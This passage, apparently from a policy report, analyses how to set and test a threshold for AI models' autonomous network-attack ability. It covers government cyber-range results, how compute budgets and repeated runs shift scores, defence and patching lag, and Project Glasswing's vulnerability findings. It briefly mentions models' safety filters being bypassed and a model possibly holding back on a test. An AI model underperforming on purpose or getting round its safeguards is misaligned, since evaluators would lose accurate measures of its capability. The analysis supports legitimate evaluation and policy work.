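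The average number of steps completed is easy to misread because later steps take more work. In AISI's earlier paper, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI judged this equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours a human would need (43%). A threshold set at half the steps would therefore represent well under half the work.

The Last Ones range has planted weaknesses and no defenders. AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberate route in. The model has to gain administrative control of a research network, starting from a machine without credentials. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for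 GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

The result is impressive, but a fault in the set-up made the task easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and nobody responded to alerts. The test therefore provides much more evidence about what these models can do inside a network than about whether they can break into one.

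### How the test conditions change the score

A larger token limit can raise a score substantially. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. The number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those failures look the same as failures caused by a lack of ability.

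The effect also differs between models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models generally scored higher at large budgets and solved harder tasks more reliably there. Two models with similar scores at a small budget may score very differently at a large one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of capability against compute rather than a single score. AISI still uses its 2.5-million limit to track trends, because a constant limit makes results comparable across years. An agency that wants to know what an attacker could do has good reason to use a much higher limit.

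A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, its chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Even a model with a 5% success rate has about a 40% chance.

Whether 30% or 97% is the better measure depends on how a failed attempt affects the attacker. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try as often as they can afford. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, though AISI's ranges impose no penalty for setting off an alarm.

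The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which is reasonable for repeated runs on one range but not for an average over many challenges. A model that always solves three challenges in ten and never solves the other seven also scores 30%, and it would still score 30% with ten attempts at each.

The number of attempts and the compute per attempt also interact. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker could divide the 50 million tokens into 25 attempts of 2 million each. If those attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time, making them a better use of the money than one long attempt. But about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to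 50 million tokens, and short attempts would probably never solve those. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where a model works in a persistent computer environment, as it does when attacking a network.

Scoring rules can also change a result. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives three scores on the public benchmark CyberGym for MDASH, a Microsoft system that searches code for vulnerabilities. MDASH scores 96% if any crash counts as a success, 90.4% if at least one of its submissions has to trigger a known vulnerability, and 86.3% if it has to choose a single submission. A threshold of 90% would cover the system under the first two rules but not the third.

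Testers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. With safeguards on, the test measures the product most customers get, including how well its filters work. With them off, as in the Zero Energy runs, it measures what someone could do after getting past the filters or stealing the model. Testing with safeguards off suits a capability threshold better, because a developer can change its filters after the test and because filters can be bypassed. Amazon's researchers reportedly got past Fable 5's within days of its release. Before a wide release, an agency would want both results.

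### What a threshold has to state

"Able to carry out a network attack without human help" is therefore not yet a threshold. A usable version might cover any model that completes The Last Ones in at least 30% of 100 runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run, a named scaffold and no safeguards. In general, the definition has to fix:

- the tasks, including the version of each range and the access the model starts with;
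- the compute per run, the number of runs, and whether one success is enough or the model needs a minimum success rate;
- the scaffold, the tools, and whether the model can use the internet;
- whether safeguards are on;
- what counts as success, and whether the model learns that an attempt has failed;
- what happens when the result is too close to call.

A detailed written protocol is more important when the test is classified, because outsiders cannot check whether the NSA changed a token limit between two models. Without one, a developer could not tell whether it had received the same test as its rivals. A protocol can become outdated, but the agency can at least see what it is changing when it updates one.

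### Combined models and extra compute

Kaushik also objected to how agencies would measure capability, arguing that tests of single models miss systems that combine many smaller ones, and that a weaker model given more compute may cross a threshold it previously fell below.

His example of a combined system is MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) supports his general point, but the system it describes is not a crowd of small models. MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents, but each agent is a role with its own instructions and tools, so many agents can share one model. Frontier models do the difficult reasoning, while distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, do the high-volume work. Suleyman and Gallot name only three models in the strongest version before August 2026: GPT-5.4, its smaller variant GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.3 Codex.

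Some of MDASH's agents map the code and the places where an attacker could reach it, while others look for possible flaws. A separate group then argues for and against each finding. After the system merges duplicates, further agents try to build an input that triggers the flaw. Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication, four of them critical. Using commercially available models, it also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, while the next-highest entry at the time had 83.1%.

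GPT-5.4 had not completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests, so a threshold at that level would have missed a model that Microsoft has used in a leading bug-finding system. This is good evidence for Kaushik's point, but it has limits. CyberGym gives the system the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, which makes it a very different task from attacking an unfamiliar network. Rival entries may have used different models and different scaffolds, so the five-point lead does not show how much the system itself contributed. Microsoft's experts put much of their own knowledge into MDASH, including a plugin that builds test files for one Windows logging component, and an attacker would have to supply something similar. The results also come from Microsoft, which is developing MDASH for customers.

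The August 2026 version comes closer to Kaushik's description. Microsoft's small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, handles up to 90% of the tasks, and the larger GPT-5.4 handles the hardest 10%. Microsoft says this halves the cost, but it has published nothing showing that small models alone would do as well.

The evidence for his point about compute is stronger. AISI describes a recent model whose 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The best model's horizon was about 2 hours at the smaller budget, so the weaker model did better than the stronger one when it had twenty times the compute. A three-hour threshold would cover neither model at 2.5 million tokens but both at 50 million. However, several older models never finished The Last Ones, even with up to 100 million tokens per run. Extra compute seems most likely to move a model past a threshold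 it was already fairly close to.

Stating a budget partly answers the second objection because it makes clear what a pass or a failure means, but someone still has to choose the budget. AISI wants to identify the point at which more compute stops unlocking harder tasks, but it found no such point on its ranges up to 100 million tokens. An agency could instead base the budget on what an attacker would pay. Irregular calculates cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost $168 and every run succeeded, so a success cost about that much. If a model cost the same per run but succeeded only 5% of the time, a success would cost about $3,400, which a serious criminal group could easily afford.

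A dollar budget buys more tokens as prices fall, so more models will pass even if the models do not change. A token budget keeps results comparable from year to year but gradually stops reflecting what attackers can afford. For a fixed threshold, the token budget seems better, provided the agency reviews it as prices fall.

One way to answer the first objection is to test systems as well as models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the unit of risk is the model together with its scaffold, tools and freedom to act. An agency could keep one strong reference system and put each new model into it. This looks practical, because Microsoft says it can compare a new model with MDASH's current ones by changing a single setting. But no agency can test every combination that an attacker might assemble from several companies' models. The order's covered category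 also applies to models, so a system built entirely from uncovered models would have no obvious place in it.

Retesting after release accounts for changes an agency could not have known about beforehand. Scaffolds improve, and a developer may update a model without giving it a new name, as the two Mythos checkpoints show. A second test can lead to new limits on a closed model, and for an open-weight model it at least shows how far the baseline has risen. Retesting would also leave less to settle during the 30-day review. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them.

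### Scores close to the threshold

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs from about 11% to 60%. GPT-5.5's rise from two completions to three within about two weeks may be due to chance alone. The rise from three to six between the Mythos checkpoints could also be due to chance. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs, the checkpoints would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think the improvement was real, though.

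Suppose an agency covers any model that completes a range in at least three of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 20% would meet the threshold by luck about 32% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% would miss it about 17% of the time. With 100 runs and a threshold of 30 completions, both errors fall to between 1% and 2%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, which a government could easily afford. Time could be a greater problem. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so one copy of the range could host about 17 such runs in 30 days. To finish 100 in that time, the agency would need to run several copies at once.

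A model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold will score above or below it more or less by chance, however many runs it is given. The agency could set a band around the threshold and either run more tests on models that fall inside it or treat them as covered. It should also pool all of a model's runs. If a developer could take the ten-run test three times and keep the lowest score, the model with a 40% success rate would escape coverage about 42% of the time.

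NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete attack. Reporting these intervals is good practice, but they capture random variation and don't account for poorly chosen tasks or a token limit that is too low. A model may also score below its ability because the test set-up fails to bring that ability out or because the model holds back, so a low score deserves less trust than a high one.

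### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark can no longer be used to tell models apart once they all score near the top. Mythos Preview completed every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Every frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

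An outgrown benchmark can still support a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 60% and every new model scores 100%, the test correctly places them all above it. But the agency cannot tell how far above the threshold each model is, so it cannot rank the models or choose a sensible higher threshold. Models may well outgrow the benchmark around the time that every new model is covered, which is when the agency most needs to measure the differences between them.

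Harder tests are not always fine-grained enough to help. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the two Astra models always did, so completion rates alone cannot support a threshold between the Astra models. Their time and cost per run do differ considerably. FrontierCyber can still measure stronger models, since neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenge in its "Elite" group. However, its difficulty levels are predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "Hard" challenges (17%) than on the "Easy" ones (14%). If an agency raised its threshold from Easy to Hard based on these labels, the new threshold might be no harder for that model to reach.

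New tests also take time to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt.

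## Calibrating the threshold to current defences

Solving Zero Energy does not show that a model could break into any particular hospital or bank. An agency that wants to base its threshold on what current defences can withstand has to link test scores to attacks on real systems. Neither the order nor the published accounts of the framework give a method for this, but a workable one would have four steps: choose the systems to protect, describe how well their owners defend them, find the level of ability at which new attackers could succeed, and add a safety margin.

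### From danger to a test score

The agency can start with the systems the order mentions, which are government networks, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also has to specify which harm it wants to prevent, because reading a hospital's email probably takes less skill than shutting down its wards.

To describe the defences, the agency needs to know how old the software is, how quickly staff install patches, whether anyone watches for alarms at night, and how far an intruder could get with one stolen password. Owners' answers are not very reliable. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, described in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), every industrial security chief who answered expected their plant to keep running even if attackers took over its ordinary IT systems, but their engineers were less sure. Authorised test attacks would give better evidence,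 and the agency could use the results to build a replica of each kind of network with its real weaknesses left in. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. A replica of an ordinary network should therefore probably run software about three months out of date.

The third step depends on who the attackers are. Some intelligence services can already break into most networks, so the relevant level is the one at which a model enables attacks by people who couldn't manage them before. The agency could give two groups of people with modest computer skills the same replica to attack. One group would use only the baseline, including the best open-weight model, and the other would also have the new model. If both groups get in, the new model has added little. Trials with people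 are slow, so the agency would more often let models attack alone, even though this can miss a model that is dangerous only when it assists a person.

An attack can be feasible even if the model does not succeed every time. If each run costs *c*, an attacker willing to spend up to *B* on one success needs a success rate of at least *c*/*B*. Runs on Zero Energy cost about $170 each, so with a budget of $3,400, a 5% success rate would be enough. An attacker on a live network would need a higher rate if failed attempts alerted the defenders.

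The agency then runs models of different abilities against each replica and looks for the score at which they reach the required success rate. The table below shows an example using models with different 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The success rates are invented to show the method.

| Model's 80% horizon | Rural hospital | Regional bank | Large cloud provider |
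|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 45% | 7% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 70% | 25% | 1% |
| 32 hours | 90% | 50% | 6% |

With a required rate of 5%, attacks become feasible at about 2 hours for the hospital, 8 for the bank and 32 for the cloud provider. But attackers would pay more to get into a cloud provider, because many other organisations depend on it. If they would spend $34,000, the required rate falls to 0.5% and the critical level to 16 hours or less. A target's higher value therefore offsets part of the benefit of its better defences.

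The safety margin covers what testing misses. AISI's larger token limit lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, so an agency that tested only at the smaller limit would have to divide its threshold by about seven to allow for attackers who spend more. It would do better to test at the larger limit and keep the margin for things it can't test, such as scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Some test conditions already lower the threshold before the agency adds any margin. For example, if nobody in the replica responds to alarms, models succeed more often than they would on a live network. Too large a margin would bring models under coverage earlier than necessary, because halving a threshold measured in hours brings that date forward by one doubling time.

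### One threshold for unequal defences

If the agency calibrated to the hospital, the weakest of the three, the threshold would be near 2 hours and would cover many models, including the weaker one that AISI found could manage about 4 hours with enough compute. Open-weight models may well be past that level too, since Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack. If so, the threshold fails the two-bounds test, because restricting closed models would not keep the capability from attackers. The hospital would still be in danger, and only better defences could help it.

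Calibrating to the bank, as a typical system, gives a more selective threshold. The agency would then accept that models between 2 and 8 hours can endanger hospitals without any review. That may be reasonable if someone else is helping the hospitals, but it is a bad choice if the agency just assumes that hospitals are as secure as the average system.

Calibrating to the most critical system can produce a high or a low threshold, depending on which system that is. The cloud provider in the table is critical and well defended, so its threshold is high. An electricity company may be just as critical but run decades-old equipment, in which case the threshold would be about as low as the hospital's.

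Shared software also prevents a neat ranking. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that nearly every firmware maker builds on. An attacker who can reach a machine while it starts up over a network may be able to run code before the operating system's protections are active. Large data centres often start machines this way, so a cloud provider could at first be more exposed than a small hospital, though it would probably install the fix sooner.

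It would therefore make sense to set separate thresholds for finding new flaws and for exploiting published ones. A model that finds new flaws in code that experts have examined for years threatens the software suppliers, and through them everyone else. Exploiting published flaws on neglected networks mostly threatens organisations that patch slowly. An agency could cover any model that crosses either threshold, using a vulnerability-research test calibrated to the suppliers' code and a network range calibrated to the networks of organisations that patch slowly.

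### The parts of the defence lag

All these levels would rise if owners repaired their systems, and the defence lag determines how soon. For a single flaw, the lag has five parts:

- **Discovery.** The EDK II flaw went unnoticed for 16 years. AI has shortened this part the most, and several organisations with early access to Mythos Preview told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast.
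- **Confirmation.** Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check that no fix exists. In a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which Help Net Security also reports, nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees closed or set aside findings without fully verifying them, for lack of time.
- **Writing the patch.** This took two weeks on average for serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).
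- **Distribution.** A fix to EDK II has to go through firmware companies such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, and usually a computer maker as well, before it reaches the owner of a machine.
- **Installation.** This can take a few days or, as ENISA's survey shows, more than three months.

Attackers often exploit flaws before defenders can patch them. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a March 2026 finding by the security company Mandiant that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. With that gap, an organisation that installs a patch three days after its release would be exposed for about 10 days, and one that takes three months would be exposed for about 97. The average covers only flaws that attackers use, including those they find first. When defenders find a flaw first, the danger begins when its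 details become public. According to Hackaday, attackers with AI tools now need only hours to turn those details into a working exploit.

CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) reports that about 100,000 vulnerabilities were publicly listed in 2026 by mid-November, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. An agency that measures how long owners take to fix all vulnerabilities will therefore overestimate the defence lag. The time they take to fix the few that attackers will use is a more useful measure, but nobody knows in advance exactly which those are, and AI may increase their share by making exploits easier to write.

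Organisations can also install patches only so fast without risking failures. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Security experts and US officials told CNA that rushed patching was probably a major factor in a series of outages that disrupted banking and travel, although the causes were still unclear. Emergency patches change basic components that other software relies on, and organisations often install them without full testing. A hospital may therefore be sensible to wait a week while it tests a patch.

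Protecting against a whole kind of weakness takes much longer than fixing one flaw, because the same few people have to deal with all the flaws. By 8 October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If those reviews took about six months, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years at the same pace, even if the models found nothing more.

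### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, is the best available test of how much a head start achieves. Conditions were favourable because the first 50 or so partners were large organisations with skilled staff. Few power, water and healthcare organisations took part until Anthropic added 150 members in June, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports. Other organisations probably take longer to put defences in place.

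Anthropic also ran its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. By 22 May, the scan had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them.

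The average of two weeks per patch seems hard to reconcile with only 75 repairs out of 530. The average probably includes only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. It leaves out slow repairs until they are finished, so early on it understates how long repair takes.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent and still within the usual 90 days before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do this work were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Later counts can show whether the number improved once the 90 days had passed.

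| Count | Date | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 6,202 (model's estimate) | 75 of 530 reported |
| Open-source flaws of any severity | 22 May 2026 | 23,019 (unreviewed total) | 97 of 1,596 reported |
| Partners' flaws, plus Anthropic's own | October 2026 | about 134,500 verified | more than 9,300 patches |
| Open-source flaws of any severity | 2 November 2026 | 37,966 (mostly unreviewed) | 217 of 5,083 reported |

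The figure of 97 repairs comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. The October figures come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, which reports 129,000 flaws that partners verified between April and July and 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), an Italian report, adds the number of patches and notes that the data came from only 33 organisations. Dividing the number of patches by the number of flaws gives about 7%, but one patch can fix several flaws, and partners may have repaired many more since supplying the data.

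The November figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, as analysed in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded only 15 more repairs. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of reported flaws, a lower share than in May. Recent reports can't fully explain the low share, because the 90-day period for the May reports had ended by late August.

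The ledger misses some repairs, though. VulnCheck's own search found 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic claimed 421 repairs on its dashboard in September, when the ledger showed 202. But even 442 repairs would be less than 9% of the 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

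Some of the unrepaired flaws may not be worth much effort. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic's newer self-service scanner. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low in severity. Nobody at Anthropic checks that scanner's reports first, so volunteers have to confirm them. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 listed vulnerabilities, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the 442 became public recently, and the figure doesn't show what attackers could do with flaws that are still secret.

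Almost all the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them, while VulnCheck sells competing information about vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic has withheld too much detail for outsiders to check its claims. He also disputes, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the baseline was already higher than the order's supporters assumed, which would weaken the case for restricting Mythos but would not speed up repairs.

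Companies that fix their own code seem to be much quicker. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, business customers used the older Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer, agree on a publication date or wait for a supplier. The defence lag depends at least as much on who owns the code as on how good the model is, so an agency should estimate it separately for large software companies, open-source projects and the organisations that depend on both.

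In response, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and others after 45, starting in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It is shortening the deadlines because other models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping one secret for three months protects fewer people than it used to. This fits VulnCheck's count, in which duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in under two months. Anthropic will still negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards. The shorter deadlines may push maintainers to work faster, but where they can't, attackers will learn about serious unrepaired flaws two months sooner.

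### The clearinghouse and CISA's directive

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form its vulnerability clearinghouse. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. An official said engineers from industry and government would sort, prioritise and fix vulnerabilities without duplicating effort (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). However, Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

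In August, CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, software that receives vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) says it feeds valid reports into VINCE, the system CISA already used for disclosures. CISA also planned to open a replacement for VINCE on 17 September and to require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. These changes improve confirmation and distribution. The agencies do not appear to have published how many repairs resulted, so it is hard to say whether Gold Eagle has shortened the defence lag.

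Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive saw the most value in telling organisations which patches matter and what to do when they can't install one. They were less hopeful that the programme could work at scale. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said that CERT/CC, the university group behind VINCE, lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos thought the private sector was already doing the job well. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline so that it could later tell whether the programme had helped. An agency calibrating a threshold would need much the same data.

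CISA's directive has more force but applies only to federal civilian agencies. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June, gives them as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and requires them to check whether intruders have already used those flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The software company Automox explains that agencies had about two weeks under the older rules, or 15 days for internet-facing systems. If exploits come seven days before patches, the change cuts the longest permitted exposure for an internet-facing system from about 22 days to 10.

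The directive achieves this by requiring less elsewhere. When CISA looked at one agency's systems, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and most patches could wait for the next upgrade, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). This is a good use of limited staff if CISA's rules correctly identify the most urgent vulnerabilities. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether they comply. Rural hospitals and community banks do not have to meet these deadlines.

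### When replacement takes years

A weakness in encryption may be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, because organisations may have to replace a method they have built into thousands of products. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in current use (summarised in The Paypers, 2026). The agencies did not identify the encryption methods. After consulting the companies, they concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they still wanted government and industry to upgrade faster because they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar models.

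CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, in separate guidance that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two assessments are compatible if the danger is some years away. The NSA recommends post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. It told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor whatever they can't upgrade immediately.

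The timetable is slow by the standards of AI. The United States and Britain aim to finish the upgrade by the start of 2031, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* says a June 2026 order gives federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most valuable systems. Even the 2031 date is about 49 months after the statement, at least four times Kaushik's 6 to 12 months. Past experience suggests the date could slip. Qryptonic (2025), a security company that sells help with such upgrades, cites a NIST paper that puts the full transition from the Triple DES cipher to its successor AES at 23 years.

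The replacement may also need revision. Days before the statement, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on structured lattices, a kind of mathematics used in post-quantum encryption. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security, and the attack would need a quantum computer that nobody has built. Still, organisations would be unwise to install a new method in a way that makes it as slow to replace as the old one.

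Almost every frontier developer would probably pass a threshold calibrated to current encryption before defences could catch up. Such a threshold would also protect less than one for network attacks, because a model has to carry out each break-in but needs to discover a mathematical attack only once. If the method leaks, people can use it without the model. Upgrading encryption also does not protect data that spies have already copied and are keeping until they can decrypt it.

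### Whether AI will favour defenders

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because developers will use strong models to remove flaws before they release software. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who now works for a venture capital firm, told CNA that AI helps attackers but is above all a "valuable friend" to defenders. Defenders can examine source code that outsiders may never see, they can get models early, and a flaw they remove is gone for every attacker.

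The opposing argument is that attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to confirm every finding, fix it without breaking the software and get users such as hospitals to restart their machines. Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it. As Luta Security argues, finding a vulnerability does not fix it, and AI has so far sped up finding vulnerabilities much more than fixing them.

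Both arguments can be correct, because the first is mostly about the long-run outcome and the second about the transition. Suppose a product has *k* flaws that current models can find, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using each one. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^*k*. With 100 flaws, that chance is 99.4%. Repairing 50 of them lowers it only to 92%, repairing 90 lowers it to 40%, and repairing 99 lowers it to 5%. Defenders could therefore repair flaws steadily for a long time before their systems became much safer, and Glasswing's open-source repairs are far below 90%.

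Anthropic accepts that there will be a risky period in which models find flaws quickly and people repair them slowly. A threshold set in 2026 has to suit that period, so optimism about the 2030s is not a reason to set it higher. That optimism is relevant to whether the government will need a threshold permanently, but it mostly applies to software that someone still maintains. Old hospital equipment whose maker has gone out of business won't benefit from better development methods until the hospital replaces it.

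The long-run claim also assumes that defenders can eventually find and fix all the serious flaws. They may not be able to if each stronger model finds kinds of flaw that earlier ones missed. Mythos Preview found many flaws in Firefox soon after Opus 4.6 had searched it, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption, though Mozilla's engineers may simply have searched harder the second time. If a much stronger model searched the repaired browser just as thoroughly and found only a handful of flaws, that would be good evidence for the assumption.

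## Estimating how soon every frontier release is covered

If most defenders need far longer than a few months, how long a threshold stays selective depends largely on how soon other developers reach it. Kaushik estimated 6 to 12 months. A short calculation can test that estimate, given how fast hacking ability grows, how far rivals trail the leader, and how fast defences improve. Researchers have rough measurements of the first two, but nobody seems to have measured the third.

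### Why hacking ability spreads

The argument that dangerous capabilities appear at one or two developers and then spread predates Mythos Preview. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the spread to the falling cost of training.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes training as two conversions. Hardware converts an investment of *i* dollars into *b* arithmetic operations, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into a level of performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same money buys better performance (the "performance effect") and the same performance costs less money (the "access effect"). For example, the cost of training a program that correctly labels 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test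 collection, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

Pilz and colleagues then imagine a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes some level. At first nobody can afford to reach it. The largest investor reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual, by which time the largest investor has far surpassed it. If an agency had set its threshold at Capability X, every frontier release would be covered by then, even though the largest investor had kept its lead throughout.

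Their figures also give a rough estimate of the follower lag. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 24 months, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition about every 9 months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given level of performance about every 6.5 months (1/(1/24 + 1/9)). A rival with half the leader's budget would therefore reach the leader's present level in about 6.5 months, and a rival with a tenth of the budget would take about 22. Image recognition before 2023 is an imperfect guide to hacking in 2026, so these numbers only show that one might expect a lag of several months between companies with broadly similar budgets.

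Copying can shorten the time other developers need to catch up with the leader. Methods leak when staff change employers, and other researchers often discover the same methods independently. A rival can train on the outputs of the leader's model, and a capable intelligence service may try to steal its parameters. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can use its capabilities without training their own.

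Pilz and colleagues also describe forces that widen the leader's advantage. The largest developers have increased their spending faster than everyone else, have become reluctant to publish their methods, and in some cases design their own chips. But a growing lead does not keep a fixed threshold selective, because how far the leader goes past the threshold does not affect when the next company reaches it. Secrecy does delay the next company, which has to rediscover what the leader knows.

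### A formula for the selective period

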